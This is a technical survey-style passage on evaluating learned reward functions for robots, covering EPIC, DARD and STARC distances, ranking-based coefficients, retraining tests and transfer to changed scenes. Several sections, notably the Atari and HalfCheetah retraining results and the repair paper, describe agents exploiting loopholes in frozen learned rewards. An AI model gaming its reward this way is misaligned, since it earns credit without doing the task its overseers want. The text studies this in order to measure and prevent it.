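| Reward | EPIC, random moves | EPIC, expert moves | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
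| From comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| From demonstrations, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| From demonstrations, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small EPIC distance from the true reward trained good policies, whichever moves the researchers used to compute the distance. But the four fall into two groups, one very close to the true reward and one very far from it, so the table shows that EPIC can tell a good reward from a bad one but gives little reason to trust it to rank two good ones. In the changed maze, the reward learned from comparisons was farther from the true reward than the one learned from labels, yet it trained the better policy.

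The Mirage reward looked nearly perfect on random moves and on expert moves, because neither policy often reached the misleading spot. A mixture of the two did reach it, because the expert moves led around the wall and the random moves strayed from the direct path. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions for this reason. A black-box test of a reward, including training a policy on it, can't detect an error in a place it doesn't cover.

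EPIC can also detect errors that testing a policy in one environment would miss. In a small grid world, the researchers compared two rewards that had the same best route along a row next to a cliff, and found an EPIC distance of 0.27 between them. The difference matters if the floor is slippery, because one of the rewards then favors a route farther from the edge, despite its higher penalty.

EPIC is fairly quick to compute. For a set of hand-written rewards on a simple task, it took less than two hours, or 17 seconds at lower precision, while a method that searched for the closest equivalent reward took 31 hours. That search also gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards, which should have been zero. Correlating the returns of whole runs gave a similar error, 0.56, because the runs began in different states and so had different leftover potentials.

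*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* used EPIC to measure the distance between a reward and the true reward as the former was being learned from preferences in a small grid world. After 400,000 steps the distance began to grow, so further training made the learned reward worse.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that regret, the true reward lost by following the learned reward, cannot exceed

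16 K ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions that the best policies for the two rewards make. If one of these policies always makes the same transition, but that transition is only one in nine of those compared, K must be at least 9.

The bound covers any environment in which the condition on K holds, including untested ones, but it is very loose in the three-state example. There, K is 9 and the reward's root-mean-square size is 1.73, so the limit on regret is about 2,490 times the distance. For the lenient reward this gives roughly 1,250, although no policy in the example can lose more than 30. The limit would be informative only at distances below about 0.012. The theorem does establish that regret falls to zero as the distance does.

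A large distance doesn't guarantee a large loss. If a robot's actions have no effect on what happens next, every policy gets the same return, so regret is zero for any reward.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's canonical form draws S and S′ independently, so it pairs states that could never follow each other. Gleave and colleagues did this deliberately, since a move that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward is unreliable for such moves. For example, a home robot never teleports across a room during training, so a neural network could assign any reward to that move.

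In the three-state example, suppose the arm can move only one place at a time, so it can never go straight from far to goal. Suppose also that a network has learned the shaped reward perfectly for all the other moves but gives this one −9 instead of 21. This error could not affect any policy. Yet the wrong value enters the averages in the canonical form and raises the EPIC distance from 0 to 0.62, even if the final correlation covers only the seven possible moves.

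Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to predict what can happen next. The formula looks much the same:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

The difference is that S′ is now drawn from the states that the model predicts after an action in s, and S″ from those it predicts after an action in s′. This avoids most impossible moves, but not all, because S″ may not be reachable from S′. For example, if s is far and s′ is near, S′ could be far and S″ could be the goal, and the last term would again include the jump from far to goal. The second step is the same correlation as before.

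One check used a reward that had correct values for possible moves and random noise for impossible ones. In a task where the agent had to avoid bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true reward was more than 0.6 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. The policy trained on it did as well as one trained on the shaped true reward.

The results for Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, are more relevant to real learned rewards. A policy trained on the true reward achieved a return of 82.4.

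| Reward learned from | EPIC, random moves | DARD, random moves | EPIC, expert moves | DARD, expert moves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 0.175 | 0.184 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.170 | 0.251 | 32.8 |

EPIC puts the worse reward slightly closer to the true one, while DARD ranks the two rewards correctly with both sets of moves. The size of a DARD distance is harder to interpret. With random moves, the distances of a reward that trained an excellent policy and one that trained a poor policy differ by 0.014. In the task with the balls, a reward at a distance of 0.110 trained a policy at least as good as the one trained on the true reward.

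DARD can work poorly for robots when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, as a reward based on distance to a goal does. All the moves available at one moment then have nearly the same reward, so subtracting their average leaves mostly noise. In PointMaze with random moves, a good learned reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. When Wulfe and colleagues made the time steps five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. They had already lengthened the steps in Reacher and added a reward for reaching the goal, so the results in the table come from a setting that suits DARD.

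The model of the environment can also be wrong. Replacing the simulator with a neural network changed most distances very little. But a model trained on ordinary driving might never predict a crash, and two rewards that differ only in how they score crashes could then appear equivalent under DARD. The researchers note that including some crashes among the compared transitions would solve this.

### STARC and the choice of environment

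Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that EPIC and DARD miss another kind of equivalence, between rewards that have the same average over an action's possible outcomes. If a push succeeds half the time, a reward of 3 for success and 0 for failure averages 1.5 per push, the same as a reward of 1.5 regardless of outcome. These two rewards rank all policies identically in that environment, but not in one where pushes succeed more often.

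STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that treats such rewards as the same. Each member puts both rewards into a canonical form, divides them by their size and measures the difference. One canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ follows from the action in the real environment, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. V takes the place of the potential. If the fixed policy in the three-state example moves to each state with equal probability, V is 10 everywhere for the true reward, and the result is again 2 for reaching the goal and −1 otherwise.

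Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits the worst possible loss and that a large one implies that a large loss is possible. They measure the loss against the gap between the best and worst policies, which they argue is what matters. A loss of 5 is serious if the best and worst policies differ by only 6. EPIC's bound instead uses the size of the reward, which can be large even when that gap is small.

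The researchers compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the closest STARC equivalent. Details of the calculation mattered at least as much as the choice of method. A different way of measuring size and difference raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and another lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052.

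The distance between two reward functions can be calculated exactly only in small environments, so on Reacher the researchers estimated it from samples. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. This order is correct, so such estimates can be used to rank candidate rewards, but not to confirm that any one of them is close to the true reward.

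STARC's guarantees also hold for only one environment at a time. Someone who reuses a reward after moving the furniture has to repeat the calculation with transitions from the rearranged room, whereas EPIC is designed to work for any room. However, EPIC may penalize a reward for errors that could never matter in a particular room. Recorded data also contain only a small share of the possible transitions, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes a distance intended to be more robust to these gaps.

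### When distance fails to predict performance

The experiments above found that rewards closer to the true one usually trained better policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found no such link for rewards that language models wrote and revised as code. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on ten simulated manipulation tasks and 0.08 on simulated movement tasks. For single tasks, it ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. On the manipulation tasks, the policies improved over five rounds of revision, but the distance from the reference reward fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10.

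The set-up may explain part of this. All the compared transitions came from a competent policy, so the distance could not reflect errors in situations that only a bad policy reaches, which are the errors that a mixture of moves exposed in Mirage. All the methods also produced rewards far closer to the reference than chance, which left only a narrow range to compare. A more basic reason is that the reference was one engineer's way of writing down the task, and a reward can be quite different from it and still train a policy that does the task well. So although a small distance is good evidence for a reward, a moderate one is only weak evidence against it.

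### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

All these distances need a second reward function. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient replaces it with a person's ranking of trajectories. The earlier formula for it left out ties. With ties, it is

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P and Q count the pairs in the same and in the opposite order, as before. X counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y those tied only for the person.

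Suppose a person watches three runs of an arm that starts far from the goal. In the first run the arm stays there, in the second it stops near the goal, and in the third it reaches the goal. The person prefers the third run and considers the other two equally useless. The lenient reward also ranks the third run above the first, but it ties the second with the third and ranks the second above the first. The person and the lenient reward each separate two pairs and agree on one of them, so the coefficient is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. The shaped reward gives the third run a return of 27 and the other two 0, so its coefficient is 1.

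Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if and only if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. In the example, an arm that starts at the goal and stays there has a true return of 30, and one that starts far away and travels to the goal has 27. The shaped reward gives them 10 and 27, which reverses the order. The proof also assumes that trajectories never end. In a short clip, the potential of the last state also counts, so shaping can change the order even when both clips start in the same place.

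*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people write rewards. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Five participants saw only the return their reward gave each clip, while the other six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 20 percent of attempts for the first group and 63 percent for the second. The difference is barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and its size is very uncertain because the standard errors are 20 and 18 percentage points. Participants who saw the coefficient found the work less demanding but still adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

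The coefficient is less informative when there are few comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used 400 preferences from a racing simulator to test whether the coefficient predicted which trained drivers would be preferred, and found that it did so reliably only above a certain number of preferences. The main experiments had collected 10 per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few for the coefficient to help. Sampling error is also large with so few comparisons. If a reward agrees with 32 of 40 independent comparisons, its coefficient is 0.6, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. With 320 of 400, the interval narrows to between 0.52 and 0.67.

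Researchers also use these measures to train rewards. Muslimani and colleagues developed a smooth version of the coefficient that a neural network can maximize, and found that it captured distinct driving styles in Gran Turismo better than the standard method. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses EPIC distance to train a reward model for robot manipulation. A good score on the training data is then no longer independent evidence, so testing such a reward requires new comparisons or transitions.

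### Working without a true reward

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reward distances as particularly suitable when the data include true rewards. Recordings of a physical robot working for a real user do not include true rewards, so a researcher needs something else to compare the learned reward with.

One option, suggested by Gleave and colleagues, is to learn several rewards with different methods or data and group them by distance. A large group is more likely to be right because several methods produced similar rewards. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a source of error. Five algorithms that learn from the same demonstrations could all put too much weight on avoiding the box, just as raters fooled by the same illusion agree with each other.

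Wulfe and colleagues describe a related use for a robot already in service. When engineers retrain its reward on new data, they can measure how far the new version is from the old one, which has worked well in practice. A small distance supports using the new reward, while a large one is a reason to first inspect the transitions on which the two disagree.

A hand-made reference is another option. Wulfe and colleagues suggest that experts label the reward for a small set of demonstrations, train a benchmark reward on these labels and compare other learned rewards with it. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, which makes this useful:

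distance(learned, true) ≤ distance(learned, reference) + distance(reference, true)

If the reference reward is within 0.1 of the true reward and the learned reward is 0.2 from the reference, the learned reward is at most 0.3 from the true one. With a real user, however, nobody can measure how far the reference is from the true reward. An expert's labels may also reflect the expert's idea of the task, when the user would rather the arm took more care around the box.

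A ranking by the user avoids this problem. It also works for reward models that grade a whole video, which don't assign values to single transitions and so have no EPIC distance. On a physical arm, the experimenter would start all the rollouts from the same position and include clumsy, failed and risky ones, showing the dangerous ones only in simulation. At the rate Sandhu and colleagues measured, 12 rollouts take about 50 minutes and give 66 pairs, although the pairs overlap and so carry less information than 66 separate comparisons. Once the user has ranked the recordings, the experimenter can score any number of learned rewards against that ranking, including ones developed later, without running the robot again.

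## Testing a reward by retraining and by changing the scene

Ranking recorded runs only measures how a reward scores existing behaviour. To learn what a robot will do after training on that reward again, or in a different room, researchers freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from scratch and judge the policy by another standard, such as the true reward in a simulation. They can run this test in the original scene or in a different test domain.

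### How a wrong reward passes in one scene

A learned reward overfits to its training domain if it leads to good behaviour there but bad behaviour in the test domain. Some of the Fetch robots' rewards overfit in this way, putting too much weight on avoiding the box. Such an error can be large without affecting behaviour in the training scene, as an invented example shows.

A robot can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or reach for a goal, which is worth 1 minus a penalty proportional to its exposure to an obstacle. Exposure grows the closer the arm gets to the obstacle and the longer it stays near it. The best path to the goal has an exposure of 0.2 in the training scene and 0.6 in the test scene, where the obstacle is nearer to the goal. The user's true weight on exposure is −1, but the robot has learned −2.

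| Scene | Exposure | True reward for reaching | Learned reward for reaching | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Reaches |
| Test | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Stays |

In the training scene, the robot does what the user wants. Training a new policy there would not reveal the error, because reaching is still the best behaviour under the learned reward. In the test scene, the robot stays put and the user loses 0.4.

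The training scene allows any learned penalty p below 5 per unit of exposure, because the robot reaches there if 1 − 0.2p is positive. In the test scene, p has to be below 1.67. Every penalty between 1.67 and 5 therefore passes in training but fails in the test.

Weight alignment is a poor guide to whether a reward will fail a test. The learned weights (1, −2) have an alignment of 0.95 with the true weights (1, −1). A reward that ignores the obstacle has an alignment of only 0.71, yet it passes in both scenes because reaching is the right choice in both. To catch that error, the tester needs a scene where the robot should stay, such as one with an exposure of 1.5. Together, the three scenes show that the penalty lies between 0.67 and 1.67.

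How much the user can lose depends on whether the penalty is too strong or too weak. A penalty of 1.1 is slightly too strong and causes a mistake only at exposures between 0.91 and 1, where the user loses at most 0.09. A penalty of 0.1 is too weak, so the robot will reach at any exposure up to 10, and the user can lose up to 9. If the penalty is 0, the loss has no limit, which is consistent with Wilde and Alonso-Mora's theorem that success in one scene guarantees nothing in another.

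### Four kinds of change

Moving an obstacle is one way to change the conditions. Others reveal different errors.

| What changes | Example | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The box is closer to the goal | A wrong trade-off between features |
| Appearance or viewpoint | The box is a different colour, or the camera has moved | A reward that depends on the look of the training scene |
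| Dynamics or robot body | A motor is weaker, or the arm has different joints | A reward for particular actions instead of their results |
| Optimiser | A new policy starts from scratch, or a different algorithm trains it | Wrong rewards for behaviour the first policy did not try |

The categories overlap. Moving a wall, for example, changes both the layout and which movements are possible. If several things change at once, a poor result doesn't show which change caused it.

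### Training a new policy in the same scene

Many methods train the reward and the policy together. The policy makes some attempts, people compare them, the reward model learns from their comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. A good final policy shows that the whole series of rewards led to good behaviour. The final reward alone may not train a new policy well, because the new policy starts with clumsy behaviour that the original one stopped producing long ago.

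In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran an early retraining test on nine video games. In most of their experiments, a program compared short clips by the game's true score, and a reward model learned from these comparisons while an agent trained. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent.

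The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose while its game score fell, so the optimiser was working but the reward was wrong. During the original training, new comparisons could correct the reward model whenever the agent found a loophole, but a frozen model gets no such corrections.

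In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied what makes these failures more or less severe. Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forwards and loses some for large motor commands. Simulated users answered 2,000 comparisons in every run, but the researchers varied how long the original policy trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward.

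As the original policy trained longer, it performed better, but the new policies performed worse. A researcher who judged the rewards by the original policies would therefore have preferred the rewards that were worst for retraining.

The reason may lie in the clips that were compared. With 8 million steps, the original policy soon ran well, so nearly all the clips showed good running. With 1 million, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model in the 8-million-step case learned fine distinctions among good runs but little about how to get from bad running to good, which a new policy needs to learn first.

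Another test used a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside one. The agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed inside, which left few examples from outside. Some new policies trained on a single reward network did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

This happened because some networks predicted high rewards for outside cells that the data hardly covered. The researchers then trained five networks on different resamples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. With these ensembles, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so watching them would not have shown that the ensemble mattered.

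Averaging networks helps because it shrinks their largest errors. Suppose the best cell inside the room is worth 6 and the roughly 200 cells outside are worth 0. If one network's errors outside are independent with a standard deviation of 3, its largest overestimate is typically about 8, and the agent will leave the room to reach that cell. Averaging five independent networks reduces the largest overestimate to about 3.7, so the agent stays inside. Real networks make related errors in neighbouring cells, so these figures are only illustrative.

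It is unclear how far these findings extend. HalfCheetah's true reward is nearly a weighted sum of quantities the network receives, and McKinney and colleagues do not know whether the same mechanism caused the failures in Atari. They tested the ensembles only in the grid. Longer training did not harm retraining in the small grid where it increased the EPIC distance. They suggest that in such a simple setting the original policy either finds the best behaviour for the current reward or fails completely, which leaves little room for gradual decline.

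*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats the test for a method that adds a learned correction to a flawed reward. New policies mostly did well, both from different random starts and with longer training. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, however, they got worse when trained for many more steps than the researchers used when learning the correction. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps. This may produce a usable policy, but a reward that works only if training stops in time does not fully capture the task. A retraining test should therefore also run longer than the original training.

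### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A new policy may also use a different algorithm or different settings. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this with hand-written rewards in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They call a reward overfitted if it does better than an alternative under one set of training conditions but worse over a wider range.

Their test used a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward in this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

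The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked them by how many training steps the agents spent without hunger. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlations between pairs of settings were only 0.04 to 0.12. For 107 rewards tested with four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

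These rankings reflect learning speed as well as final behaviour, because every step of training counts towards them. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore rank very differently if one is harder for a particular algorithm to learn from. The low correlations show that a reward's performance under one algorithm poorly predicts its performance under another, but they do not show that most of the rewards describe the wrong task.

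Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. To check whether each reward described the task correctly, they calculated its best policy and compared the result with the true goal. 83 percent of the rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent passed when they were in opposite corners.

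One participant's reward gave the agent 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. On the smaller grid, the food was between 3 and 9 steps from the water, depending on the layout. The agent had about a 73 percent chance of walking 3 steps without becoming thirsty, but only a 39 percent chance of walking 9. Under this reward, the best policy was to go and eat when the food was nearby, but to stay at the water and collect 0.5 per step while hungry when the food was far away.

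The study also looked for overfitting to algorithms among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68 percent), an earlier reward had outperformed the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure may be somewhat high because a difference of 20,000 steps over 5,000 training runs, or 4 steps out of 200 per run, was enough to count, and because each final reward was compared with all of the person's earlier ones under all three algorithms.

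Learned rewards can also fail in harder layouts, because a wrong reward can pass a test in an easy scene whether a person or an algorithm chose it. They could plausibly overfit to a training algorithm too, although Booth and colleagues did not test learned rewards. Researchers often try several versions of a reward-learning method and keep the one whose policy performs best. If they train all the policies with one optimiser, they may select a reward that happens to suit that optimiser.

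Most participants (83 percent) set rewards by judging how good each state was, without working out what those rewards would total over a run. Booth and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts made the same mistake when training an agent through feedback. An algorithm that treats such feedback as the true reward will learn the mistake.

### New dynamics and a new body

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but a learned reward can include shaping in a form that works only for one robot. Suppose an algorithm learns the shaped reward from the earlier three-state example and stores one value for each state and action. In training, pushing right moves the arm from far to near, so the algorithm stores a reward of 9 for pushing right when the arm is far away.

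The new robot's motor is wired in reverse. Pushing right leaves a distant arm where it is, but the learned reward for doing so is still 9. The best policy under that reward is to push right forever, for a return of 90. The true return of this policy is 0, while pushing left would bring the arm to the goal and earn 27.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method to avoid this problem. A classifier learns to tell steps in the demonstrations from steps taken by the current policy, while the policy trains to make the two indistinguishable. The classifier's estimate that a step came from a demonstration has the form

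D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of shaping. They can absorb whatever depends on how the training robot moves, so g can represent the goal. After training, the researchers discard h and use g as the reward.

They prove that this works if the true reward depends only on the state and the training environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect. In that case, a state-only reward that produces the optimal policy in the training environment equals the true reward plus a constant, so it has the same best policies under any dynamics. A state-only reward can't represent preferences about the actions themselves, such as a wish for the robot to use gentle motor commands.

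In one maze experiment, the path to the goal went around the left side of a wall in training and around the right side in the test. The new method consistently trained policies that reached the goal only in its state-only version, and no other method did so. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward turned the robot to face forwards and crawled with the hind legs. It scored 130.3, well below the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward. A policy that had copied the demonstrations nearly perfectly on the original robot scored −58.8 and did not move forwards at all, so its performance in training was no guide to whether it would adapt to a new body.

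Later results are less encouraging. In PointMaze, for example, policies trained with a state-only reward performed poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how the policy optimiser and the environment affect whether the method can recover a transferable reward, and proposes combining two optimisers.

A new environment also brings a new source of error. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of learning a reward from drivers on a test track and using it on city streets. The final policy can be wrong because the demonstrations gave a wrong reward, or because the algorithm has too little information about how things move on the streets. If the true reward is available, training another policy on it in the new environment helps to separate these two causes.

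*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which both the dynamics and the goal change. Its method learns separate representations of the dynamics and the goal so that it can combine them in new ways. With limited guidance from the new setting, it transferred better than earlier methods on simulated control tasks and a simulated robot. The test data for Robometer, a reward model that takes video as input, include robots that were not in its training data.

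### New positions, objects and camera angles

A video reward model must work in scenes that look different even when the right behaviour is the same. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, which learns a reward from five demonstrations. FLORA tracks points on the gripper and the objects in three dimensions and records their positions relative to an object, which removes most of the scene's appearance. A language model then writes a short program that converts these movements into a progress score, and a search procedure tunes the program's numbers.

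The researchers compared FLORA on eight simulated tasks with ReWiND, a reward model that predicts progress from video and an instruction. In the table, "progress" is the rank correlation between the reward and elapsed time in successful runs. "Ranking" is how well the reward's order of successful, partly successful and random runs matches the order given by the simulator's reward.

| Test scenes | FLORA, progress | FLORA, ranking | ReWiND, progress | ReWiND, ranking |
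|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Gripper and object shifted 40 cm | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Camera rotated 30 degrees | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Objects with new colour and size | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

FLORA is better in every row, but it also loses accuracy. With new objects, its ranking score falls by 0.27, to the level ReWiND reaches in its training scenes.

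Xu and colleagues then reused the reward on a physical Franka arm that had to open a box. For each changed scene, they trained a new policy for 30 minutes and ran it 20 times.

| Change | Successes with a success signal only | With ReWiND | With FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position shifted 5 × 5 cm | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Position shifted 10 × 10 cm | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Camera moved by nearly 45 degrees | 0 | 2 | 15 |
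| First new box | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 0 | 17 |

After 40 minutes of training, the policies trained with FLORA and ReWiND both succeeded in 20 out of 20 runs in the original scene. Users who saw only those runs would have had little reason to prefer either reward. The policies' success rates differed greatly in the changed scenes, but the exact rates are less certain. For example, 15 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a long-run rate between about 53 and 89 percent, and that range doesn't account for variation between training runs.

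These success rates mainly show how well FLORA guides learning. Its learned progress score enters the reward only through potential-based shaping, so in theory a separate success signal alone determines the best policy. This guarantee doesn't help if the success detector fails in a new scene. The progress score can also slow the robot down when it has to undo some progress. For example, the robot should pull a jammed peg partly out and try again, but FLORA penalizes the backward movement.

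The demonstrations have to cover enough of the task. The researchers varied the demonstrations for one simulated task, pulling a lever, and measured the ranking score at familiar and shifted positions.

| Five demonstrations | Familiar positions | Shifted positions |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the full range of positions | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Cover half the range | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Cover one eighth of the range | 0.89 | 0.17 |
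| Full range, three of them noisy | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Full range, all of them noisy | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The first three rewards look equally good at familiar positions, but the one learned from the narrowest demonstrations is almost useless at shifted positions. It has overfit to the training domain, as in the invented example, and a test at familiar positions can't detect this.

A test that uses only successful runs can mislead too. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network, the progress score at shifted positions rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the ranking score fell from 0.57 to 0.52 at those positions and from 0.80 to 0.60 in the training scenes. The network had learned how successful runs unfold but was worse than the program at recognising failures, which a new policy produces in large numbers.

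*TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses touch, which many changes in appearance don't affect. Sensors on a gripper's two fingers measure how their surfaces deform, and a network estimates progress from these measurements. Contact with a cube produces much the same measurements wherever the cube is. The researchers trained the network on successes and failures with the object in one position, then trained policies with the object elsewhere.

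Adding the touch reward to a basic task reward raised success at threading a nut in simulation from 34 to 56 percent. On a physical arm, it raised success at picking up a cube from 37 to 97 percent and at inserting a peg by 10 percentage points. The policies on the physical arm learned only from recorded runs, and in that setting a robot can sometimes do well even with a wrong reward. But the recordings and the algorithm were the same with and without the touch reward, so the difference must come from the reward.

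ReWiND, a visual reward model, transferred much less well. After training it on several object positions, the researchers found that the gap between its average rewards for successful and failed runs was 0.5 at familiar positions and 0.1 at new ones. Touch, however, provides no guidance before the fingers reach the object. In a successful gear-assembly run, the visual reward rose while the gripper approached and then levelled off, whereas the touch reward kept rising until the task was done. Using both rewards improved learning further.

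Ignoring details that vary between scenes can also remove information the user cares about. Wu and colleagues divide the touch measurements by the largest value in each sequence. This helps the reward transfer between objects but removes the absolute force, so the reward can't directly penalize a robot for gripping too hard. They also add the progress estimate itself at every step instead of the change in progress. The shaping theorem doesn't cover this, so the touch reward could in principle make it worthwhile to hold an object firmly without finishing the task.

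### Asking questions with the test domain in mind

If researchers know where the robot will work, they can use that knowledge while the reward is still being learned. This is the purpose of the method that Ellis and colleagues tested on the feeding task. It uses sample trajectories from the test domain to calculate f(w, w′), a measure of how similarly two sets of weights score them, and picks the question Q with the highest value of

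Σ E[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w″)]

The sum covers the possible answers q, and the averages are over weights drawn from the robot's current distribution. For each answer, the formula gives more influence to pairs of weights that would both have made that answer likely. Its value is the average agreement expected in the test domain among the weights that remain after the person answers.

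Suppose that in the invented example the penalty for exposure could be 1 or 2, and the robot is also unsure whether the user cares about the arm's height. All four combinations are equally likely. Height makes no difference in the test scene, so f is 1 if two sets of weights lead to the same choice between reaching and staying, and 0 otherwise. The robot can ask a question that settles the penalty or one that settles the weight on height. If the user answers without error, each question provides one bit of information, so the two tie under the information gain rule. The formula gives 1 for the question about the penalty and 0.5 for the other, so the robot asks about the penalty.

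The robot can ask this question even in the training scene. It can show a clumsy run that reaches the goal but passes close to the obstacle, with an exposure of 0.6, and ask whether that is better than staying put. A user with a penalty of 1 will choose the clumsy run, and one with a penalty of 2 will choose staying put. This comparison separates the two users, which the best path in the training scene can't do.

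One experiment used trajectories with 15 features. In the test domain, ten of them took values close to −1 or 1 instead of varying smoothly around 0, while their averages and spread stayed almost the same. Even with this subtle change, the new method's rewards matched the true ones in the test domain better than rewards learned from questions chosen for information gain. The new method also did better in a text experiment, where simulated users compared comments from a forum about pets' health and the learned reward was then tested on comments about philosophy.

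The formula can't use the true reward, so it measures agreement among the rewards that the robot still considers possible. Those rewards may all lack an important feature. The robot also has no reason to ask about a difficult situation if the sample trajectories leave it out.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. Their algorithm first cycles through the available dynamics to estimate the reward reliably, then selects the dynamics that should most reduce its uncertainty for further demonstrations. They prove limits on how many demonstrations it needs to learn a reward that transfers to any dynamics. The rate at which more demonstrations improve the estimate does not depend on how many environments are available, so the expert does not need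 to give a large set of demonstrations in each one.

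## Scoring reward models on recorded robot video

Every retraining test requires training a new policy, which can take hours of robot time for each reward and each scene. Developers of video reward models therefore usually start with a quicker test. They collect recordings of robot attempts, have people judge them, and measure how closely the model's scores match people's judgements.

This practice assumes that a model that scores recordings accurately will also train a good policy. Some evidence supports this, but it depends on how accuracy is measured, and researchers use at least three measures.

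### Three measures of accuracy

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the model's score and the human label:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

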